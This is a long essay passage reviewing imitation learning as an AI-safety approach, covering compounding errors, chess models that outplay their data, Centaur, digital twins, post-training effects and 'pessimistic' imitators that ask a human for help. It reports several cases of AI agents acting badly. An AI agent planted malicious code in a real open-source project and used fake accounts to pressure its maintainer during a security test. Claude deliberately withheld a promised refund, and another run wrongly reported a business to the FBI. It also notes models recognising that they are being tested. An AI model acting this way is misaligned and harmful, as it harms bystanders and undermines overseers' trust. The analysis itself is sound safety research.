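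The robot's behaviour at step eight depends on how it approximates an action it can't perform. It might stop, repeat the previous step, or press the new part into place without fastening it. It might also record the brakes as replaced, because the mechanic always did so at the end of a job. If the mechanic had known she couldn't fit the new brakes, she would have left the old ones in, so none of these tendencies comes from her.

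The brake repair shows a limit to Yudkowsky's trust in a slightly less intelligent copy. Such a copy can do harm without any new motives if it attempts everything the original would have attempted. A less able person would usually learn to take on easier jobs, but a behaviour-cloned imitator learns only from the records of someone who didn't need to do that.

Christiano's most obvious remedy is to replace matching with maximisation. Developers could infer the person's goal and train the robot to achieve it by whatever means it has. The robot would then stack the blocks slowly, and it would leave the brakes alone if the inferred goal included keeping the car safe. However, this brings back the X-and-only-X problem, which imitation was meant to avoid.

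Alternatively, a human rater could score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, giving slow stacking a high score and an abandoned repair a low one. This keeps the robot closer to the person, but only where the rater understands what the robot has done. An unfastened brake part, for example, may look fine from outside.

A third proposal is for the mechanic to operate the robot by remote control, with help from another AI system that handles its basic movements, and for developers to train the robot on the recordings. These would contain only actions that the robot can perform, and would include the mechanic's decisions to turn down jobs that the robot's hands couldn't do. This seems the best of the three proposals for physical skills, since it removes the mismatch before training starts. It helps less with judgement, because if the mechanic can tell from a faint noise that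 a car needs a different repair and the robot can't, controlling the robot remotely doesn't give it that ability.

### Outplaying every player in the data

An imitator can also be more skilled than the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players below a certain rating. The networks limited to players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

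They did so only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts a human would. Near 0, it almost always picks the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest spread their choices evenly over ten different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the network plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it plays that move every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 6%. The network is then choosing the most common move among the players. Even a network that imitates a single player can play better than that player in this way, if the player's errors are random.

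Zhang and colleagues prove that a temperature of 1 can't produce this improvement if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. The network's average result is then the average of the players' results, so it can't be higher than the best player's.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. These are probably positions where weak players tend to blunder, each in a different way.

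The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were less varied, which would matter because a vote among players corrects only the errors they don't share. They did find less variety in the moves of the stronger players.

The low-temperature network differs systematically from every player it learned from, and the difference improves its play. Whether a low temperature improves other imitators depends on whether the most common human choice is a good one. It would tend to remove rare human failings and make common ones constant. The expense clerk approves 80% of taxi fares without a receipt, so a low-temperature copy would approve all of them. If most people believe the same myth, a low-temperature copy of them will state it every time.

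In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how imitators can do better than their sources even when people share misconceptions. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some of them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When the experts' errors were independent, voting allowed a model trained on 100 experts to get more than 80% of the facts right, although each expert got only 20% right.

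If people write mostly about what they know, an imitator can surpass them without relying on a vote. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time about their own subject and 30% of the time about the other's. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, a faithful imitator is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, even at a temperature of 1. In the simulations, models trained on text from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts came close to perfect accuracy, if there were enough experts and they rarely wrote about facts they didn't know.

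Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required combining two facts known to different experts. A model that had to answer immediately got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often appear together. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors from chess moves is not evidence that an imitator can devise solutions that human experts could not. Combining facts that no single person knew all of goes a little further, although Abreu and colleagues did not study the discovery of new skills. These results still weaken the reassurance in *Conditioning Predictive Models* about the limits of a pure imitator's abilities, because an imitator of many people can have their combined knowledge and make fewer mistakes than any of them.

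## How models trained on human behaviour act in unusual situations

Psychologists and survey researchers give people and language models the same new experiment or questionnaire and compare the answers. This is easy to do, whereas in other fields it is often impossible to put a person in the same new situation as the imitator.

Of these language models, researchers can use base models and Centaur, a base model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, to test imitation alone. They can't use chatbots such as GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini for this, because those have also been through *post-training*, which means all training after text prediction, including reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences between answers. Even when post-training uses imitation, the examples show how a helpful assistant would reply, not how a typical voter or shopper would.

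### Predicting choices in new experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from the base model Llama 3.1 70B. They gathered records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote them out as text. In a typical transcript, a participant reads the rules of a game with two slot machines, presses a key to choose one, sees how many points it won, and chooses again. The researchers trained the model to predict only the keys that participants pressed.

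The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on three experiments that differed from its training data. One had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, although the training data included only games with two machines or more than three. The last used logic questions from a law-school admission test, and the training data contained no experiments on logical reasoning. The table gives the average log loss on people's choices, in nats, so lower is better.

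| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Number of machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Whole subject (logic) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Losses can't be compared across rows because some tasks are harder to predict than others. Within each row, Centaur predicted people best. Centaur's loss of 0.44 means that it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the key the person pressed, compared with 56% for Llama. The psychologists' model did badly with three machines, where its loss of 0.98 was only slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing among three options.

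Centaur also predicted people well in six other new kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger collection. Its predictions were again better than those of the model it came from, by a fairly small average of 0.28 standard deviations.

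These results suggest that an imitator can still match human behaviour after some changes to a task, but the changes were mild. The participants were still pressing keys in a laboratory game or answering test questions, and Llama had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about logic puzzles before Centaur's training began.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found a larger effect of novelty. They trained 14 smaller base models on the same 160 experiments. Eight closely comparable models differed by only 0.028 nats in how well they predicted new participants in those experiments, but by 0.244 nats on 18 experiments that were not in their training data. On the familiar experiments, all 14 did better than the best base model without the extra training, but only three did on the new ones.

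A model's score at imitating people in familiar situations was a poor guide to its score in new ones. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones on the familiar experiments but clearly better on the new ones. Robots showed a similar pattern, as a broadly trained model coped with changes that made more narrowly trained models fail.

### Whether Centaur uses the task or only the pattern of choices

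People in experiments often repeat their last choice or alternate between options, so a model can predict them fairly well without understanding the task. According to *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when the researchers removed the task and left only the earlier choices. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

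*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports similar tests on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two tasks when the researchers removed everything except the sequence of keys. It beat them on all four when the researchers removed only the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever came before or after. Its predictions were worse in all these conditions than with the full text, so it made some use of what the researchers removed.

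The paper concludes that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. I don't think the test with the letter J shows this. The transcripts came from people who had never seen the instruction to press J and who kept pressing other keys. After 50 lines in which a participant ignores a rule, a good model should predict that the participant will keep ignoring it. Only the first few choices could show whether Centaur predicted that people would obey.

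Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on their own models, using 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the transcript:

share retained = (loss from guessing − loss with the part removed) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full transcript).

Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.49 with the full transcript and 0.59 with part of it removed, the model has kept half its advantage over guessing.

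Without the instructions, the models retained 84% of their advantage over guessing. Also replacing the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases like "a shape" or "some points" reduced the figure to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With only the earlier choices left, it was −26%. Shuffling the order of earlier trials made little difference in an experiment where each trial was independent, but it changed the predictions in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

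The models evidently used the content of the experiments, and choice patterns alone were not enough on average. However, a transcript full of vague phrases is also unlike anything in the training data. A model that only lacked information should have done no worse than guessing. These models did worse, so they were still making fairly confident predictions that were wrong. Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, so part of the criticism still holds. If an experiment kept its familiar layout but gave participants an unusual goal, a model that relied mainly on the layout could fail to account for the new goal.

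### When the model has to follow its own choices

All these tests gave the model a real person's earlier choices and asked it to predict the next one. In use, a model that imitates people has to continue from its own earlier choices, and it can do this badly even if it predicts a real person's next choice well.

Suppose a game has two slot machines, and the better one becomes the worse one halfway through. A person plays machine 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change, and plays machine 2 for the remaining 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a model that followed this rule when playing on its own would never switch machines. The driving network that learned to brake when the brake light was on made the same mistake.

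Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on a game like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. In some runs, Centaur settled on one machine early and never left it. In others, it seemed to switch at random. The version of Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted better to the swap when it played alone. However, the study compared the models' play in this game with a simple mathematical model of learning, not with people.

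The other two tasks did have human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, players must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

In the *horizon task*, people get either one or six free choices between two machines. Trying the machine they know less about is more useful when they have six choices left, and people do so more often. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this difference, although the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in their simulations of the same task, Centaur explored about as much as people and scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. The two research teams used different measures, and a model can match people's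 average score without changing its behaviour for the same reasons they do.

Centaur's simulated choices can still be useful for developing theories of human choice. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed such theories from 50 experiments on simulated participants, with Centaur simulating 25 in each. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people and report that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans.

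### Drift in long runs

Repetition is an old problem in base models. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, easily gets stuck in a loop if it always continues with the most probable text. Each time it repeats a sentence, another repetition becomes more probable. People do not write like this, so the model is departing from the human writing it was trained on, and it does so consistently in the direction of more repetition.

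Whether a model's text becomes repetitive depends on how developers choose words from its predictions. When GPT-2 drew each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, its text tended to become incoherent instead. An exact imitator of human writing would avoid both faults. Both are forms of compounding error and show no sign of a goal.

Finished chatbots depart from human behaviour in other ways. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations in which two copies of the model had no particular task. In nearly all of these, the copies soon turned to philosophical discussion of consciousness, and many ended in expressions of gratitude, spiritual language or near silence. The model reached a similar state in about 13% of some longer tests that gave it a task or role.

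This drift is very consistent, but it is hard to say how far it departs from human behaviour because Anthropic did not put pairs of people in the same position. People with nothing to do would normally end the conversation. Claude Opus 4 had also been through reinforcement learning. Post-training encourages models to be warm, curious and agreeable, and two agreeable speakers could push each other further at every turn. The same test on a base model would show whether text prediction alone is enough to cause the drift.

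*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) compared language models with one human volunteer at running a simulated vending-machine business, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. The volunteer finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than $2,200, but its worst run ended below the $500 it had started with.

Every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude misjudged whether a delivery had arrived, decided that the business had closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Other runs ended with the model forgetting orders or giving up. The failures didn't cluster around the point when the models' memory filled up. They also had no common aim, so they look more like compounding errors than an inner agent pursuing a goal. The human comparison was one volunteer working for about five hours, which is too little to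 show how often people would fail in similar ways.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer test from the same developers, the instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then deliberately didn't pay it. Unlike the earlier result, this behaviour served a goal, but the instructions had supplied that goal, and some human shopkeepers would have done the same.

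### Standing in for particular people

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions on behalf of one real person, using information about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1, a finished chatbot, with one person's answers to more than 500 questions in its prompt. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to hiring by algorithm.

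Peng and colleagues scored each answer by how close it was to the real person's answer, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins, which were given hundreds of the person's other answers, averaged 0.748. GPT-4.1 scored 0.746 when given only basic facts such as age, income and politics, so the other answers added almost nothing. It scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629.

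The twins were somewhat better at ranking people than at matching their answers. Across the outcomes, the correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the models that had only basic facts. A correlation of 0.20 is low, but people are hard to predict. Even a conventional statistical model, trained on up to 650 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, had a correlation below 0.29 with other people's answers.

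The twins also differed from people in consistent ways:

- **Too little variety.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- **Stereotypes.** On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.13 from the answer of a model that had only the person's basic facts, and 0.25 from the person's own answer.
- **Too much knowledge and logic.** The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they were less prone to common errors of judgement.
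- **Slanted opinions.** They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.

People tend to keep an option that someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous version of the experiment but none in a newly designed version, a difference that testing only well-known experiments would have missed. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had encountered the famous version in training. If so, the twins matched people in that version by repeating a published result, and were more rational than people in the new one, where they had no result to repeat.

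Twins that Peng and colleagues built from Centaur did worse than those built from GPT-4.1. They suggest several possible reasons, including Centaur's older Llama base model and the difference between the new studies and its training data. Training Centaur to imitate people in one set of experiments was evidently not enough to make it better than GPT-4.1 at imitating people in another.

Models' answers vary too little partly because of prediction itself. Suppose two people have the same profile, but one answers 1 on a seven-point scale and the other 7. A model that minimises average squared error would answer 4 for both, removing all the variety. An exact imitator would answer 1 half the time and 7 half the time. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models kept between 67% and 85% of the variance in people's answers, while a *random forest*, a standard statistical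 method that is not a language model, kept 72%. The loss was small on party-political questions and severe on questions of personal judgement.

Other studies of simulated respondents mostly agree. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), the twins' answers about trust in health care bunched around the middle of the scale. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models can match shoppers' average answer while poorly matching the spread of their answers. No model predicted the distribution of purchase quantities better than a baseline that ignored differences between the experiment's conditions. When predicting whether people bought anything, most models either gave the same answer every time or reversed the human pattern.

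*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) is a partial exception. Its models stood in for security experts and gave too much weight to answers the experts rarely chose. Repeated runs of the same model produced nearly identical distributions, so the difference from the experts was systematic rather than random.

It is less clear that new questions make these deviations worse. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested models on 22 questions before the human answers existed. The simulated distribution differed detectably from the human one on 20 questions for a model with no survey training, 21 for a model trained on answers from 2025, and all 22 for a model trained on answers from 2024. On six questions repeated from the 2025 survey, no model's distribution differed detectably from the human one.

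The model with no survey training also passed the test on those six questions, so they may have been easy to predict for reasons other than familiarity. Survey training raised the average variance of the simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among people, but the detailed distributions remained wrong.

There is stronger evidence that models imitate some groups less accurately than others. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. These groups are probably better represented in the text that language models learn from, so an "unusual" person here means someone the training data describe less well.

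### The same model before and after post-training

Researchers can compare a base model with the chatbot made from it to find out which deviations come from imitation. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such pairs on 59 economics questions from a Pew Research Center survey. Each model gave interview answers as a member of the public, sometimes with a description such as "Republican" or "upper-income". A second model sorted the answers into the survey's categories.

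The base models' answers were closer to the real distribution than the chatbots' in every comparison, but they made social groups too similar. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the chatbots'. If 40% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agreed with a statement, a base model would typically show a gap of about 14 percentage points and a chatbot a gap of about 40. Exaggerated stereotypes therefore seem to come mainly from post-training.

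The chatbots usually estimated public opinion more accurately when the researchers asked them directly what percentage of people would give each answer than when they played members of the public. They had information about public opinion that they didn't use when role-playing. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may be playing an assistant who is playing a voter, so the same character would shape its answers for many different voters. They acknowledge that post-training might make answers less varied without any such character.

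These pairs show the combined effect of all of post-training. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) examined the stages separately, using published versions of one model from each step between the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the finished chatbot, Tulu 3. The models answered six questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of people in 12 countries. In the table, a spread of 1 means the models' answers varied as much as people's.

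| Version of the model | Answers matching the person's | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After imitating example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |

Half the spread in answers disappeared at the imitation stage, before any reinforcement learning, so not every difference between a base model and a chatbot comes from rewards. The model had learned to imitate an assistant whose answers are more uniform than the public's. Ziaei gave the base model a different style of prompt from the other versions, which may explain some of the change. The base model didn't imitate people exactly either, since its answers varied more than theirs. Always choosing the most common answer to each question matched individuals 52.6% of the time, more often than any of the four versions did.

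Ziaei also trained some of the models on real survey answers. The most accurate version, trained on preferences, matched people 57.9% of the time but had a spread of only 0.50. The spread was 0.11 for Nigeria and between 0.70 and 0.87 for Western countries. Drawing answers more randomly, at a temperature of 1, raised the overall spread only to 0.51. Here, training worsened an existing failure for a population unlike those the model represented well. A smaller family of models had only a slight gap between Western and other countries, so the problem is not universal.

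The cleanest comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning used a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, whose spread was 0.73 before training. Imitation of survey answers raised its accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9% and reduced the spread slightly, to 0.68. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers changed very little. With a reward meant to encourage a realistic distribution, it raised accuracy to 47.5% but cut the spread to 0.21. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove far more human variety than imitation does, even when the reward is meant to preserve it.

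The broadest before-and-after comparison is the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which used Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Across three families of models, nearly every base model predicted people better than the chatbot made from it. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. In the Qwen family, however, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

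The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make characteristic mistakes when they reason, and post-training rewards correct answers, so we would expect a chatbot's reasoning to become less human. Rewarding correct answers probably also explains much of the excessive rationality in the digital twins. Binz and colleagues tested whether chatbots were simply too certain of the most common human answer, but this didn't explain the whole gap. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference to the predictions of either kind of model.

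Post-training can make a model more human-like, as Centaur's extra training did. The effect depends on whom or what the model is trained to resemble. The choice of demonstrator can also change a model's behaviour far outside the training examples, as in the emergent misalignment experiments, where a model became malicious after learning to imitate insecure code.

### An attack during a security test

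On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual transfers of data out of their research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the AI agents in the test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to measure what they could do.

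Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted.

This may be imitation, since people have attacked software projects in the same way. In 2024, developers discovered that someone had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and had then hidden a back door in it. Accounts that were probably fake had pressed the maintainer to hand over more control. Journalists and security researchers wrote about the case at length, so a model trained on recent text could easily have learned the method from people.

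But knowing the method doesn't explain why the model used it. Mythos 5 had also been through reinforcement learning, which can reward an agent for completing a task and persisting when blocked. The test gave it a hacking goal, tools and few restrictions. Any of these could have contributed. A model that only imitated security testers might have behaved quite differently, since most testers know they mustn't attack bystanders.

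In October, AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had done this. When the researchers replayed the scenario, the model didn't attack less often if they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Similarly, the chatbots estimated public opinion well but performed poorly as members of the public. A model can predict what a decent person would say about an action without that prediction controlling what it does.

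To attribute the attack to imitation, researchers would need to test a base model and human security testers in the same set-up, with the same goal and tools. The base model might fail simply because it can't manage a long task, so they would also need to test versions from each later stage of training. AISI's replays compared finished Claude models. The newer ones attacked less often, but their output also described the situation as a test more often, so we can't be sure that they would attack as rarely if they did not identify it as a test.

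## Whether an imitator can recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help

If an imitator can't tell from the files how the clerk would treat a yen claim, it could pass the claim to the clerk. It would then depart from the clerk's behaviour only where it was wrongly confident. In DAgger, the demonstrator gives the correct action for states the imitator has already reached, but here the imitator has to notice, before it acts, that it doesn't know what the clerk would do.

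The probabilities an imitator gives to actions don't reliably show whether it has enough evidence to predict what a person would do. Suppose an imitator trained on a clerk's files gives a probability of 0.8 to approving a claim. The clerk may really approve 80% of such claims, or the files may contain almost no information about them. Disagreement between different models of the clerk that all fit the files is a better sign that the imitator lacks evidence.

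### Acting only as far as every plausible model allows

In 2021, Cohen and Hutter, with their co-author Neel Nanda, designed an imitator around this idea. Later work calls it *pessimistic*. It has a large collection of candidate models of the demonstrator, and at every step it does the following:

1. Weight each model by how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far.
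2. Set aside any model whose weight is less than a small fraction, α, of the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
4. Add up these probabilities, which usually come to less than 1, and use what is left over as the probability of asking the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three models of the clerk remain for a certain kind of claim.

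| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The imitator approves the claim with probability 0.2, rejects it with probability 0.3, and asks the clerk with probability 0.5. If all three models had given approval a probability of 0.7 and rejection 0.3, the imitator would never ask, even though nobody could predict the clerk's decision with certainty.

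The clerk's answers become new data, but the imitator's own decisions don't count as evidence about the clerk. Suppose the three models start with equal weight, α is 0.01, and the clerk approves the first four claims the imitator passes on. The third model assigned those approvals a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, compared with 0.24 and 0.13 for the other two. Its share of the weight falls to about 0.4%, which is below α, so it is dropped. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are 0.6 for approval and 0.3 for rejection, so the imitator now asks for help only 10% of the time.

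A single model can stop this imitator from acting but cannot make it act. This helps against programs that predict the clerk perfectly until the first yen claim and chase high ratings afterwards. If α is small enough to keep these programs in the set, the imitator's models disagree about the yen claim, so it asks for help. Similarly, the beings in Christiano's argument, who corrupt a prediction at an important moment, could only cause extra questions, as long as the true model of the demonstrator was also in the set.

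### What the theorems guarantee

All the guarantees assume that the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates. The chance that the imitator ever sets it aside is then at most α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. With half a million equally weighted candidates and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, this upper limit is about one in 190 million.

As long as the true model remains in the set, the lowest probability that any model in it assigns to an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own probability of taking that action. The imitator will therefore never take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

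Other actions can become somewhat more likely than under the demonstrator. Suppose the third model in the table is the true one, so the clerk approves 20% of these claims. The imitator approves 20% by itself and refers another 50% to the clerk, who approves a fifth of those. Altogether, 30% are approved, 1.5 times the clerk's rate. In general, a step can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 + θ, where θ is the probability of asking. If θ is 0.5 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions could become up to about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as likely. The imitator therefore stays close to the demonstrator over a long run only if its requests become rare.

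Cohen and Hutter proved that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. The imitator may keep asking forever, but not at a steady rate. For example, it could ask with probability 1/√t at step t. After a million steps, it would have asked about 2,000 times and would be asking about once every 1,000 steps.

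Their main theorem shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator. The upper limit on its probability with the imitator goes to zero as its probability with the demonstrator does. Earlier guarantees assumed that losses had a maximum and that the imitator could start again after a failure, like a self-driving system that gets a new car after every crash. This theorem assumes neither, so it is better suited to irreversible disasters. It does assume that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it. That would be false if staff could tell which claims the clerk had read and then sent the padded ones to the imitator.

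A simulation of a travel agency illustrates the method. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by deciding on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature to appear with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹², or about 531,000, possible models. Clients quit if their recommendations clearly don't follow the pattern they want. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Three in eight steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those.

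The theorems guarantee far less than this. With the agency's settings, the limit on the sum of the cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for 10⁵⁰ steps. The limit on unlikely events is no help even for an event the demonstrator would cause once in a trillion runs. The theorems therefore mainly prove that an imitator can, in principle, become both independent and safe. The simulation suggests that it may need far fewer questions than the theorems allow, at least when the candidates are simple and include the correct one.

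### A safer limit for an optimiser

An ordinary imitator is a weak restraint on reinforcement learning because it gives some probability to things the human would never do. For example, if the imitator pays 1% of duplicate claims, an optimiser can pay all of them with a KL divergence from the imitator of 4.6 nats per duplicate.

Cohen and colleagues show that the pessimistic imitator removes this loophole. While the true model of the clerk is in the set, the imitator's probability for each action is no higher than the clerk's. The optimiser's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the clerk:

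KL(optimiser || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(optimiser || clerk).

A limit of 14 nats on the first quantity therefore also applies to the second. Paying a duplicate would add an infinite number of nats, because the clerk never does it.

The drawback is that the optimiser can't always act. In the example with three models, the two lowest probabilities add up to 0.5, so any policy that always decides for itself diverges by at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per claim. Twenty such claims would use up a budget of 14 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser decline to choose, and ideally ask a human instead. They also accept that keeping a system close to human behaviour limits how far its abilities can exceed a human's.

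Nobody has tested this on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computation. If the candidates are limited to programs that run quickly, a computer could carry out the method in principle, but there are far too many programs to check. Choosing a suitable α also requires estimating the initial weight of the true model, even though nobody knows which model is true. Cohen and Hutter concede that it is often unrealistic to assume that the candidates include the true model.

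The later theoretical paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a learner that can question a mentor and apply the answers to similar situations. Its total shortfall and its number of questions both grow more slowly than its running time, even though some mistakes are permanent. However, an imitator that relies on similarity has to identify which situations are similar in the ways that matter. For example, a claim for 900 yen looks much like a claim for 900 pounds, although the amounts are very different.

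### Stopping at the first disagreement

The pessimistic imitator learns on the job from a demonstrator who is always there. Many imitators instead learn in one place and then work in another, where actions have different effects. Surbhi Goel, Jonathan Pei and James Wang designed a method for this case, *SeqRejectron*, in *Learning When to Stop*. Its imitator should meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** It rarely stops in the environment it was trained in.
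- **Soundness.** In the new environment, it does almost as well as the expert up to the moment it stops.

An imitator that always stops is perfectly sound, and one that never stops is perfectly complete, so only the combination is useful.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the method works as follows:

1. Collect all the candidate policies that match every recorded action from the old environment.
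2. Choose one of them to act.
3. Choose a small number of the others as *validators*, using recordings of the situations the expert met in the new environment.
4. Let the chosen policy act for as long as every validator would do the same, and stop at the first disagreement.

In the expense example, "convert to pounds, then decide as usual" and "refuse any meal over 100" both match all the old files. If the imitator acts on one rule and uses the other as a validator, it stops at the ¥900 bowl of noodles because the two rules disagree.

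The acting policy could depart from the expert's before any validator disagrees with it, but a fairly small number of validators can make this unlikely. If 99 validators and the expert's policy were drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 100 would be equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the expert's would disagree before all the validators at most 1% of the time. The real expert's policy isn't drawn at random, but a theorem from game theory shows that some way of choosing validators gives the same limit whichever policy in the pool is the expert's. The number of validators needed depends on the error rate the developers will accept, not on the length of the task.

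The number of recordings needn't depend on the length of the task either, if the imitator uses the same parameters at every step. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 2.1 million recordings from each environment guarantee that the imitator stops in at most 10% of familiar runs, and that its extra cost before stopping in the new environment is at most 10% of the largest possible total cost. Reducing both limits to 1% takes a hundred times as many. By comparison, plain behaviour cloning needed about 14,000 demonstrations to reach 1% when the environment didn't change.

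Experts who act partly at random are harder to check, because two policies may differ slightly at every step without any one difference being large enough to signal a problem. For such experts, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. Halving the guaranteed error can then take up to 16 times as many labelled demonstrations. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the guarantee weakens gradually, depending on how often the best candidate departs from the expert.

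The recordings from the new environment don't have to include the expert's actions. Dashcam videos from another city show the situations a good driver gets into, but not how the driver turned the wheel. But someone must already have done the job in the new environment. The firm could, for example, list the yen claims that reached a human clerk in Osaka. No one can supply recordings of a trustworthy person who was able to take over the world, so the method doesn't cover the situation that most worries critics of imitation.

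### Validators that share a blind spot

Practical versions replace the full set of matching policies with a few trained networks. Goel, Pei and Wang tested one on five simulated tasks, each with 30 demonstrations from the familiar environment. The expert took over whenever the imitator stopped. The table shows what share of the gap between the unaided imitator and the expert these handovers closed.

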